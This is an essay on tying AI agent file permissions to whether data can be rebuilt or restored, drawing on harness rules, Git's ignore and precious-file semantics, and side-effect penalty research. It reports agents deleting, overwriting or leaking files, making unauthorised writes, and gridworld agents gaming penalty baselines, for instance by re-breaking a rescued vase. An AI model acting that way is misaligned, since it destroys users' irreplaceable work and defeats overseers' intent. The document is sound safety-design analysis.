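# Regenerable and irreplaceable data as a basis for AI agent permissions

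## What can be rebuilt, what cannot, and why a permission might depend on it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell that runs typed commands, a file editor, or the control interface of a cloud provider. The model writes each call, and a separate program, the harness, runs it and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task ends or the user stops it. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are harnesses for programming work. They usually run with the full privileges of the person who started them, so an agent tidying a project folder is able to delete everything in it.

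*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a working attack, 44% concerned overwritten files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Among the cases with a known outcome, 40% could not be fully reversed, 31% were easy to fix (for instance with a command in Git, the standard version-control program), and 29% took substantial effort to fix. People rarely report losing files they can easily rebuild, so the sample surely leans towards serious losses. Still, the wide range of outcomes suggests an obvious proposal: let agents act freely on data that someone can rebuild, such as caches, compiled programs and downloaded packages, and restrict them on data that nobody can.

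### Permission rules and unread prompts

Before a tool call runs, permission rules determine whether the harness allows it, asks a person about it, or refuses it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Instructions in the prompt affect only what the model attempts, and the harness enforces the rules regardless.

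These rules specify tools, commands and file paths. `Bash(rm *)`, for example, matches shell commands that start with `rm`, the Unix command for deleting, whether the target is a folder of downloaded packages or the only copy of a week's work. A user can single out one folder by name, but the rule syntax cannot express "whatever this project could rebuild". Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that, by default, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let their file tools write anywhere in the project folder without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before writing. Both defaults apply to the whole folder, even though a software project keeps its most and least replaceable files together.

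Asking for approval of every action is an unreliable safeguard because people tend to stop paying close attention and keep clicking, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which also cites a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. Of the practitioners, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had grown less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, so care with code does not seem to carry over to approving actions. Both surveys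 rely on self-report, so they probably overstate how careful people are.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, describes most production approval prompts as a raw command on a single line. This is part of the problem, because someone who sees `rm -rf dist` learns what will run but not whether `dist` can be recovered. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners do care about this, and they propose that prompts show whether and how an action can be rolled back.

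Reducing the number of prompts requires rules that settle some cases in advance, so the choice of categories matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people without software backgrounds each set four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 29 of the 35 on deletion. Some of those choices may reflect a reluctance to commit. But "delete something" covers both emptying a cache and destroying a record, and a person who would allow one and forbid the other has no good answer except "ask".

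### Four terms that come apart

Data is regenerable when someone can produce it again from inputs that still exist, by a procedure that still works, with an acceptable amount of time and money. It is recoverable when someone can bring it back from a surviving copy, such as a Git commit, a snapshot or a backup. Data that is neither regenerable nor recoverable is irreplaceable. "Reversible" describes an action whose effects someone can undo by any means.

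A photograph with a backup is recoverable but not regenerable, since nobody can take the same picture twice. If the backup disk dies, the photograph becomes irreplaceable, although the photograph itself hasn't changed. A folder of downloaded packages often has no backup and needs none, because the packages can be downloaded again. Deleting either the backed-up photograph or the package folder is reversible, but confirming this requires checking that the backup exists in the first case and that the download server works in the second.

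Actions other than deletion can also be irreversible. If an agent prints a password into a public log, the file that held the password is intact, but nobody can take back the disclosure. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore puts disclosure in the same class as unrecoverable destruction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) uses a narrower test, counting an action as reversible only if the runtime (roughly, the harness) can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot. Under this test, deleting a file from a remote store outside the runtime's control is irreversible, even if the store's owner keeps backups.

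### When data counts as regenerable

Data can be rebuilt only if the inputs survive, the procedure still runs, the cost and delay are acceptable, and someone present has the authority to rebuild it.

Operating systems have long given rebuildable data its own place. The Filesystem Hierarchy Standard, which lays out where Linux and similar systems keep their files, says that an application must be able to regenerate or restore anything it keeps in */var/cache*. An administrator can then delete the contents to free disk space without losing data. Apple's *macOS Library Directory Details* describes the Caches folder in much the same way and adds that apps should never rely on cache files existing. These directories give a permission system useful hints about which data can be rebuilt, but a directory's name doesn't prove that the application's developer followed the rules.

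A procedure for rebuilding data can stop working even when its inputs are unchanged. *RELAY* (2026) describes agents that restore builds of old software versions. The harness prevents them from changing the program's source, so they repair only the surrounding build environment, then rebuild, read the next failure and try again. In other cases, nothing is broken but the procedure still cannot run. Development Seed's *Offline Maps and iOS 5's Cache Cleaning Policy* (2011) discusses an iPad app for using maps without a connection. Apple's guidance assigned data that an app could download again to the Caches folder, which included map tiles. But a traveller who is offline cannot download them again, so the app kept its maps in the Documents folder.

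Programmers have long distinguished files by how hard they are to rebuild. The GNU Project's *Standard Targets for Users*, a set of conventions for build scripts, defines several levels of deletion. `make clean` removes the files that building normally creates. `make mostlyclean` may keep a few that people would rather not recompile; for the GCC compiler it keeps `libgcc.a`, because recompiling that file "takes a lot of time" and is rarely necessary. `make maintainer-clean` removes almost everything the script could reconstruct, and the conventions reserve it for the package's maintainer because some of those files may need special tools to rebuild. A user without those tools may be unable to regenerate a file that the maintainer can.

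Whether lost data can be rebuilt depends partly on who has the authority to rebuild it, and agents complicate this condition. Someone entitled to issue access keys may be able to replace a lost one in two minutes. An agent running overnight may not have that authority, and neither may a junior developer working in someone else's cloud account.

### One software project

The example is a small web application with a machine-learning feature, stored entirely in one folder on one developer's laptop. The entries describe the usual case for each item.

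| Item | Inputs survive? | Procedure runs? | Cost acceptable? | Authority present? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed source | No | None exists | – | – | Recoverable |
| Uncommitted source | No | None exists | – | – | Irreplaceable |
| `node_modules` | Yes | Yes, with a connection | Yes | Usually | Regenerable |
| Compiled output | While its source survives | Usually | Usually | Yes | Regenerable |
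| `.env` file of secrets | Partly | By hand | Varies | Often not | Irreplaceable without a copy |
| Local test database | Only with a script that fills it | If the script still fits | Usually | Yes | Depends on the script |
| Model checkpoint | If data and code survive | Usually | Often not | Only with a computing budget | Irreplaceable in practice without a copy |

Source code is a developer's original work, so there is nothing to regenerate it from. Once the developer commits it, Git keeps a copy in the project's history, and an agent that mangles the file does little harm as long as that copy survives. Git stores the history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite that too. Pushing the commits to a server removes most of this risk. The instructor who wrote the UT Austin course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* lets agents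 run nearly any shell command without asking, partly because everything the instructor cares about is already on a server. The slides advise students against starting that way.

Uncommitted source code has no other copy and no process that would reproduce it exactly. Even if an agent wrote it, asking the model again would probably produce a different program with different mistakes.

`node_modules` is the folder where npm, a package manager for JavaScript, puts the outside software packages a project uses. The project's files list the packages, a server holds them, and one command fetches them again, so all four conditions normally hold. Compiled output, the runnable program that a compiler makes from source code, meets them about as well. But a program built from uncommitted code can be rebuilt only while that code exists. If an agent has deleted the code, the compiled file may be all that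 remains of it.

The `.env` file holds passwords and access keys that the application reads when it starts. Developers usually tell Git to ignore it, so the commit history has no copy. The service behind a key can often issue a new one, but only to somebody with the right account, and other programs may still depend on the old key. (Letting an agent read the file is a separate danger, and a backup does nothing about it.)

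The test database is regenerable if a script fills it with sample rows, but irreplaceable if it holds six months of awkward cases that a developer typed in by hand. The files on disk may look much the same in both cases, and their location is only a rough guide. AWS's */var (persistent variable system data)*, part of Amazon's guide to its own version of Linux, gives the PostgreSQL database server as an example under `/var/lib`, where erasing data causes data loss. Treating data there as irreplaceable is the right default, but it is too cautious for a database that a script refills every morning.

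A checkpoint is a saved copy of a trained model's parameters. Rebuilding one can take three days and require money that nobody present can approve, even if every input survives and the training script runs perfectly. But if the model trains in ten minutes on a laptop, the checkpoint is regenerable like any other build product.

### The expected-loss rule

Yes-or-no conditions are awkward when a rebuild will probably work, or is merely slow. The choice between allowing a deletion and asking about it then comes down to comparing two costs. The expected loss from the deletion is

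**q × [r × C + (1 − r) × V]**

where q is the chance that the deletion is a mistake, r the chance that a rebuild works, C the cost of the rebuild, and V the loss if the rebuild fails. If the result is larger than the cost of interrupting a person, the harness should ask. Otherwise it should allow the deletion. For recoverable data the same formula works with "restore from the copy" in place of "rebuild".

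The numbers below are illustrative. Times are in minutes, one deletion in fifty is a mistake (q = 0.02), and a prompt takes 0.25 minutes.

| Target | r | C | V | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency folder | 0.99 | 5 | 240 | 0.15 | Allow |
| A day's work, committed and pushed | 0.99 | 1 | 480 | 0.12 | Allow |
| A day's work, uncommitted | 0 | – | 480 | 9.6 | Ask |
| Checkpoint that takes a day to retrain | 1 | 1,440 | – | 28.8 | Ask |

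For the dependency folder, the sum is 0.02 × (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 240), or 0.147. The checkpoint shows why the definition of "regenerable" needs a limit on the resources a rebuild takes, since even a rebuild that is certain to work can take so many that the agent should ask before risking the data.

The harness should ask before deleting uncommitted work unless fewer than about one deletion in 1,900 is a mistake. The decision about the dependency folder is much more sensitive to the estimates. The harness should ask there too if the chance of a successful rebuild drops from 99% to below about 97%, or if the chance of a mistake rises above 3.4%. Whoever writes the permission rules therefore needs a fairly good estimate of r.

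The formula applies to mistakes, in which an agent may delete something other than what it intended, so r should be the chance of a rebuild given that something has already gone wrong. That chance is probably lower than the folder's usual figure. Zhong and colleagues record a case in which an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and wiped the user's home directory, because the shell reads an unescaped `~` as the home directory. The values of r and V for the intended file had no bearing on the result. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) makes a related point about permission layers generally, that the rules are less difficult than reading a command as the shell will read it.

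The rule also assumes that the person answering the prompt catches the mistake, but Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that people who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Their median time per decision was 16.3 seconds, close to the assumed quarter of a minute. The scenarios involved email, cloud documents and purchasing, so the approval rate may not transfer to deleting files. Yan's study, however, did include a request to delete an old work timesheet, which went beyond the assigned task. Of the 29 people whose standing rule sent that request back to them, 17 approved it, as did 12 of the 34 people who had to approve every action one by one.

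If d is the chance that the person catches a mistaken deletion, asking saves only d times the expected loss, and a prompt is worth showing when that product exceeds 0.25 minutes. With d = 0.45, in line with the 55% figure, a prompt about the uncommitted work saves 4.3 of the 9.6 minutes. It is still well worth showing, though more than half of the expected loss remains. Each prompt about a dependency folder takes only seconds, but if fatigue works as the surveys suggest, a long run of them lowers d for a later prompt about uncommitted work. I suspect this matters more than the seconds. When nobody is at the keyboard, d is zero, so the harness has to refuse the deletion or copy the files first.

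## The 1994 file-deleting agent and penalties for unreachable states

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a "softbot", a program that carries out a user's orders on a computer. The user tells it to bring disk utilisation below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of typeset documents) without backing them up to tape. The order did not rule this out, so the user needs another way to specify which deletions count as harm.

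### Two kinds of constraint on a planner

The softbot is a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting state to a goal. It represents the world as a set of facts, such as "`paper.tex` is a file", and describes each action by the facts it makes true or false. Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows the starting state completely, that nobody else changes anything, and that actions have exactly the effects described.

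A user can then add two kinds of constraint. A `dont-disturb` constraint names a condition that no action may break at any point. This one would have saved the LaTeX files:

**dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))**

If a file is on tape or still on the disk, no action may leave it in neither place. The agent is responsible only for violations it causes, so it need not restore a file that someone lost before the agent started. One benefit of this wording is that a set of such constraints can never contradict itself, however large the set.

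Before adding an action to its plan, the planner checks whether any of the action's effects could break a constraint, and under what conditions. Deleting `paper.tex` breaks the tape constraint if the file is not on tape. The planner then has four possible responses. It can ignore the possible violation if the effect was already true at the start, but here the file exists. If the effect is conditional, it can make sure that the condition does not hold, but `rm` deletes unconditionally. It can add a step that makes the deletion harmless, in this case archiving the file first. Otherwise it must drop the action and look for another way to free space. If deleting valuable, unarchived files is the only way to reach 90%, the agent should refuse the order.

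The weaker `restore` constraint names a condition that the agent may violate while it works but should re-establish before it finishes. With `restore(compressed(f))`, an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them will compress them again afterwards. The planner first finds a plan for the user's goal without considering `restore` constraints, then adds clean-up steps and gives up on any it cannot achieve. The user's goal therefore takes priority over `restore` but not over `dont-disturb`.

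Someone has to write all of this down, including the action descriptions. The tape constraint also doesn't exempt regenerable data, so the agent would archive every compiled file before deleting it. A user could add "or f can be rebuilt" to the condition, but the planner would then need this information for every file. It would also change as the agent works, since a compiled file can't be rebuilt once its source is gone. Weld and Etzioni's planner does not infer one fact from another, so the description of deleting a source file would have to list that consequence too. Writing such descriptions is manageable for a few commands but hardly for a shell that can run any program.

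### A penalty instead of a list

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to do without the list. They worked in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. If the designer rewards an agent for crossing a room and forgets to mention a vase in the way, the agent may walk into the vase and break it. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent makes states of the world harder to reach. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the agent is penalized even though the designer never mentioned the vase.

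A penalty is also more flexible than a prohibition. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable cannot make an omelette, because it cannot unbreak the eggs. With a penalty, the agent will break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, but it will still walk around the vase when going through it would save only a few seconds. The designer sets the balance with a multiplier on the penalty.

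The penalty, called relative reachability, is

**average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)**

The current state is the one the agent has brought about, and the baseline is the state it would otherwise be in, for instance if it had done nothing. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. When actions have predictable results, R = γ^n, where n is the smallest number of steps needed and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. R is 1 if the agent is already in s and 0 if it can never get there. Taking the maximum with 0 gives the agent no credit for states that have become easier to reach.

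### A source file and an object file

Suppose a project contains one source file and the object file compiled from it. Each file can be present or absent, which gives four states. The agent can delete the source, delete the object file, or compile, which requires the source. Both files are present at first, γ is 0.9, and the baseline is doing nothing. The table gives R for each state.

| State to reach | Both files present (baseline) | After deleting the object file | After deleting the source |
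|---|---|---|---|
| Both files | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Source only | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Object file only | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Penalty** | – | **0.0475** | **0.475** |

After the agent deletes the object file, it can still reach every state, but two are slightly further away. The losses are 0.1 and 0.09, and the penalty is a quarter of their sum, 0.0475. After it deletes the source, it can never again reach the two states that contain the source. The losses are then 1 and 0.9, and the penalty is 0.475, ten times as much. No one told the agent which file was regenerable, and the penalties differ only because the compile action can recreate the object file but not the source.

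The penalty also depends on the circumstances. If the source is already gone, the penalty for deleting the object file is 0.25 instead of 0.0475, because the agent can no longer compile a new one. If a backup lets the agent restore the source in one step, the penalty for deleting the source is only 0.0475.

A slow rebuild raises the penalty for deleting the object file. If compiling takes 20 steps, R for getting both files back is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, and the penalty is about 0.417, nearly as high as for losing the source for good. The expected-loss rule similarly gave a high loss for a checkpoint that takes a day to retrain. With γ = 1, the delay doesn't matter, so the penalty is 0 for deleting the object file and 0.5 for deleting the source.

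The result depends heavily on what counts as a step. If each tool call is one step, the obvious choice for an agent that works through tools, then deleting a checkpoint from a three-day training run would be penalized as little as deleting an object file, because one call can start the run again. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, that discounting reflects the time it takes to reach a state but not what else is required to reach it.

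### Compared with what?

Weld and Etzioni assumed that only the agent changed the world. Without that assumption, the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares.

One option is to base the penalty on a comparison between the current state and the starting state. The penalty then also covers changes that other people make, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. In one test, an agent with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry human could eat it. On a shared computer, such an agent would have a reason to stop a colleague from deleting old files.

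The penalty can also compare the current state with the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In a second test, a vase was about to fall off a belt, and the agent earned a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a deviation. With a discounted penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

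The best results came from comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided both problems and passed a third test, in which the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed that test because it reaches its maximum after any irreversible action. In the file example, the simpler penalty is 1 whether the agent deletes only the source or both files, while relative reachability gives 0.475 for the source alone and 0.7 for both.

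Comparing one step at a time can miss delayed effects. An agent might schedule a deletion for midnight, and by the time the deletion happened, it would be part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues handle this by comparing what would happen next with and without the action, which requires a simulator. The exact penalty also requires R for every pair of states. Twenty files that may each be present or absent make 1,048,576 states and about 1.1 trillion pairs, even ignoring the files' contents. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is intractable beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states.

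### Learning from experience what can be undone

An agent can also learn whether its actions are reversible without a map of every state. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes a method meant to let robots practise a task without a person putting everything back after each attempt. The agent learns two policies, or rules for choosing actions. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to return to the starting position. Training the reset policy also produces an estimate of how well it would do after any given action. The program checks this estimate before each forward action and, if it is too low, cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy. A person steps in only when the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row.

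In simulation, a robot arm pushing a puck eventually earned the same reward as with ordinary training, with half as many manual resets. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended up with a higher reward. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.

The threshold works much like a permission rule that the agent learns from its own mistakes. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. That is tolerable for a simulated cheetah, but an agent working on live databases would have to lose one before it learned to avoid doing so. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed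 a block out of reach.

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to learn reversibility from the order of events. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains the idea with two falling objects. A glass is always on the table before it lies shattered on the floor. A rubber ball bounces back up, so in randomly chosen pairs of moments, "high" comes before "low" only about half the time. The method needs no human labels. It takes pairs of observations from the agent's own history, shuffles them, and trains a neural network to put them back in order. When the network gives one order a very high probability, the method treats the change as irreversible.

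Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the exact version of this score is at least half the chance that the agent will return to its earlier state. If the score is 0.05, the chance is at most 10%, given how the agent currently behaves. A low score can therefore justify blocking an action. A permission system also needs grounds for allowing actions, which the theorem doesn't provide because a high score doesn't guarantee a high chance of return.

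They used the score in two ways. One version penalises irreversible actions, and the other filters them out before they happen:

- In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, an agent with the penalty consistently solved all 1,000 test levels. Ferret estimates that only about 1% of actions in the game are irreversible but that about half of the levels need at least one, so a complete ban would have made those levels impossible.
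- In a pole-balancing task, the filter kept an agent that otherwise acted at random going for the maximum of 50,000 steps. Two standard learning methods reached at most 1,152 and 2,801.
- In a grassy field with a stone path, an agent with the filter reached its goal without spoiling any grass during training, although it learned more slowly.

The weak point is that the order of events depends partly on habit. If nobody on a project ever deletes the package folder, the project's history always shows it first without packages and later with them. Installing them would look irreversible, though one command undoes it. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) raise this problem in *Learning to Undo* and replace the network with a running record of how often the agent gets back to a state within a fixed number of steps. They also add a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state after a bad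 move. Falls in a small cliff-walking game dropped by more than 99.8%, but in their tests of the separate components, most of the improvement came from the rollback. A simulator can easily restore an earlier state, but elsewhere a rollback works only if someone saved that state.

### Every state counts the same

Relative reachability also gives every state equal weight. Suppose a folder holds a source file and a log of yesterday's test run, and neither has a copy. Most developers wouldn't mind losing the log, but with γ at 0.9, deleting either file incurs the same penalty of 0.475, because the two deletions make equivalent sets of states unreachable.

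Equal weights also make the penalty for each further deletion smaller. With γ = 1, deleting the first of many irreplaceable files adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, since each deletion halves the number of states still reachable. After ten deletions the total is 0.999, so deleting an eleventh file adds almost nothing. This is a serious defect when one command can delete hundreds of files.

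Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. The weights could distinguish the source from the log, but someone would have to judge which files matter, and the method was appealing largely because it avoided such judgments.

R also measures what the agent can reach, which may differ from what its user can reach. An agent that cannot issue access keys would receive the full penalty for deleting one, even if its user could easily replace it.

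### Bringing the idea to language-model agents

Side effects are still common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, the agent took an unauthorised action with side effects, such as writing to the wrong object. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% still included an unauthorised write.

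A language model might be able to write the missing model of the environment. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models turn descriptions of situations into formal games with explicit states and actions. For nine simple games with known rules, 134 of 135 outputs passed a mechanical check, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly. The most common fault was extra structure, as when Claude Opus 5 invented bid amounts that one game's description had ruled out. Some mismatches are harmless differences in detail, and the study did not measure their effect on judgments of reversibility, but that effect could be large. In the file example, if a generated model includes a backup that does not exist, the penalty for deleting the source falls from 0.475 to 0.0475.

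Other work avoids a formal model. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a controller to decide whether the language model should ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or commit to an irreversible one. The controller learns from the results of trying different actions from the same saved state, so the trainer needs an environment that can be saved and resumed. This is easier to arrange in training than on a live system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) penalises actions that a group of overseers, such as smaller models, score very differently from a cautious default.

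Penalties can reduce harm but make agents less useful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents whose favours for one team may harm another, absent team. An explicit penalty for harming the absent team cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the rate of favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic checks that reported errors caused by earlier actions worked better. The more informative version cut the harm rate to 20.7%, while the rate of favours rose to 87%. This feedback arrives after the action, so it helps only if the agent can still repair the damage or avoid repeating it.

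Learned caution does not always carry over to new tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that models trained without tool annotations (such as "read-only" or "destructive") tied the habit of asking for confirmation to the tools' names, and lost much of it with tools they had not seen before. Some recent designs again have people write this information down, as Weld and Etzioni did. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores tool calls using a hand-written account of which actions undo which, and *Can You Undo It?* uses labels declared for each tool in advance.

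## Git's ignore list and the proposal for precious files

Most software projects already have a `.gitignore` file, a hand-written list that resembles an inventory of disposable files. Developers use it to name the files that Git should leave out of the project's history, almost always including compiled programs and downloaded packages. A harness can read the list in milliseconds. Some Git commands will overwrite a listed file in situations where they would protect an unlisted one.

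### How Git treats each class of file

Git divides the files in a project folder into three classes. Tracked files are those a developer has added to Git, which then records their changes. Ignored files are not tracked and match a pattern in the ignore list, such as `*.o` for object files. Untracked files are the rest, such as a new source file that a developer hasn't added yet. The command `git add .` adds the untracked files in the folder but skips the ignored ones.

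*Define "precious" attribute and support it in git clean* (Thiel, 2023) opened a discussion in which Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano, explained that "ignored" has always meant both "not to be tracked" and "expendable". Git can therefore overwrite ignored files when a developer switches between branches, which are parallel versions of a project. Suppose a developer has an ignored file called `.env`, and a colleague has accidentally committed a file of the same name on another branch. When the developer switches to that branch with `git checkout`, Git silently replaces the ignored file with the colleague's. Switching back removes the colleague's copy, leaving the developer with no `.env`. `git merge`, which combines two branches, also overwrites ignored files that are in the way. If the file had been untracked but not ignored, Git would have stopped and asked the developer to move or remove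 it first.

Somebody reported this behaviour as a bug in 2011, and Nguyễn (2011) replied with a patch. In the patch's message, *checkout,merge*, Nguyễn explains that ignored files are usually generated, so Git can safely discard them by default, but concedes that people sometimes ignore important files just to keep the output of `git status` tidy. The patch added an option, `--no-overwrite-ignore`, that makes Git stop instead of overwriting ignored files. The default stayed the same, and Newren's later change, *Remove ignored files by default when they are in the way*, extended it to several more commands. Jeff King, another Git developer, defended the default in Thiel's thread. He argued that some projects track a file in one part of their history and generate it in another, and that moving between those parts would require `--force` if Git protected ignored files.

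According to Git's manual, `git clean -f` deletes untracked files but leaves ignored ones alone, `-x` deletes both, and `-X` deletes only ignored files. Adding `-d` extends the command to untracked folders, and `-n` shows what it would delete without deleting anything. Plain `git clean` does the opposite of `git checkout`, which protects untracked files and overwrites ignored ones, so Git has no consistent rule for which of the two to protect that a permission system could borrow.

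Worktrees raise the same problem. A worktree is an extra working folder attached to the same Git history, convenient for giving each agent its own copy of a project. According to Nguyễn's *worktree remove*, untracked files block the command that deletes a worktree, but "Ignored files are not precious." If an agent has built up a test database in its worktree and the project ignores database files, the command deletes the database without warning.

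### The example project after `git clean`

The web application from the first section has a typical ignore list, which covers `node_modules`, the compiled output, `.env`, the test database and the model checkpoints. The table shows how each form of the command affects the whole folder.

| Item | Class | `git clean -fd` | `git clean -fdX` | `git clean -fdx` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed source | Tracked | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
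| Uncommitted edits to a committed file | Tracked | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| New source file, never added | Untracked | **Deletes** | Keeps | **Deletes** |
| `node_modules` | Ignored | Keeps | Deletes | Deletes |
| Compiled output | Ignored | Keeps | Deletes | Deletes |
| `.env` file of secrets | Ignored | Keeps | **Deletes** | **Deletes** |
| Local test database | Ignored | Keeps | **Deletes** | **Deletes** |
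| Model checkpoint | Ignored | Keeps | **Deletes** | **Deletes** |

Bold marks the losses that may be permanent. The manual recommends `-X` for people who want to "rebuild everything from scratch, but keep manually created files". In this project, `-X` deletes the developer's hand-typed `.env` and possibly six months of hand-entered test cases. Reinstalling the packages and recompiling repairs only two of the five losses. Plain `git clean -fd` does less damage overall, but it deletes the new source file, which nothing can regenerate.

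An agent that checks `git status` before a destructive command would see the new source file but, by default, none of the five ignored items.

### Why being on the list is weak evidence

Git's documentation says the ignore list is meant to keep certain untracked files untracked. Developers ignore compiled programs because anyone can rebuild them, `.env` because it holds passwords, editor settings because they suit only one person, and checkpoints because they are too big. Only the first reason implies that the file is disposable.

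Suppose one in five items on the ignore list cannot be rebuilt, and a harness has no information about an item except that it is listed. With the first section's illustrative figures for a dependency folder, the expected loss is 0.02 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 240), or 1.04 minutes, about four times as long as a prompt takes. The list is much more useful when combined with other evidence, such as the name `node_modules` and a package list beside it.

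Patterns also match files that nobody had in mind. The Linux kernel's ignore list contains `.*`, which matches every file whose name starts with a dot. That includes `.config`, which holds a user's choices about how to build the kernel, often made with much effort. Git's documentation gives the example of a pattern for generated web pages, `*.html`, that needs an exception for one page "maintained by hand".

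A more serious case involves Jujutsu, a version-control system that people can use alongside Git in the same folder. It keeps its records in a folder called `.jj`. In a 2025 thread, *Precious files and the .jj directory*, Jade Lovelace pointed out that users have no good way to classify it. If they ignore it, `git clean -x` can delete it, and the loss can be catastrophic. If they leave it untracked, it clutters `git status` and someone may commit it by mistake. Newren (2025) replied that users must decide which problem worries them more, and added that the greatest danger in switching branches comes when some developers ignore a path that others have committed.

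The location of an ignore pattern gives a little more information about whether a file can be regenerated. Git's documentation recommends the shared `.gitignore` for files that every developer will want to ignore, such as build products, and the private `.git/info/exclude` for files specific to one person's workflow. `git check-ignore -v` shows which list a match came from, so a harness could be more careful with files matched by the private one. This would not help with `.env`, which usually appears in the shared list alongside build outputs.

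A new Git worktree contains no ignored files, so the program inside it may not start. Mux, an application for running coding agents in separate worktrees, therefore has users list the ignored files worth copying in a separate file called `.muxignore`. The examples in its documentation are `.env`, `.env.local` and `config/secrets.json`. A harness could reasonably treat that file as a list of what not to delete. In Thiel's thread, Kristoffer Haugsbakk suggested keeping a second Git repository in the same folder to track the files that the main one ignores. This is better than a label because the files can be recovered if they are deleted, provided that nothing deletes the second repository.

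### The precious-files proposal

Git's developers have discussed a fourth class of file, ignored but not expendable, on and off since about 2009. Nguyễn (2019), in *[PATCH 0/1] Introduce "precious" file attribute*, tried a version that affected only `git clean`. Bjarmason objected that the patch did nothing for users who had complained about commands such as `git pull` "eating their data". Thiel's 2023 proposal also began with `git clean`, and would have marked precious files in `.gitattributes`, a separate file that assigns properties to paths. Hamano preferred to extend the ignore list, because two files could contain conflicting instructions about the same path.

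In December of that year, Newren (2023), in *precious-files.txt*, set out a full design. It splits ignored files into "trashable" ones, which Git treats as it treats all ignored files now, and "precious" ones. A developer marks a precious file by putting a dollar sign in front of its pattern. The effects of the three kinds of line would be:

| Line in `.gitignore` | Class | `git add .` | Checkout or merge needs the path | `git clean -x` | `git clean -X` |
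|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.config` | Trashable | Skips | Overwrites | Deletes | Deletes |
| `$.config` | Precious | Skips | Stops | Keeps | Keeps |
| `!.config` | Untracked | Adds | Stops | Deletes | Keeps |

A user could still force a checkout over a precious file. The same protection would apply to rebasing, cherry-picking and reverting, which all rewrite files in the working folder. `git rm` would refuse to remove a submodule (a project nested inside another) that contained precious files. A new option, `git clean --all`, would delete files of all three classes.

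Newren (2023) considered the reverse arrangement, in which Git would protect ignored files unless a developer marked them as trashable. This change would have broken existing builds, and because trashable files far outnumber precious ones, developers would have had to list most ignored files twice. Those are good reasons for Git to keep its default, but they matter less for a permission system. A harness that treats unlabelled ignored files as irreplaceable shows more prompts but breaks no builds, and a short list of familiar names such as `node_modules` would remove most of the extra prompts.

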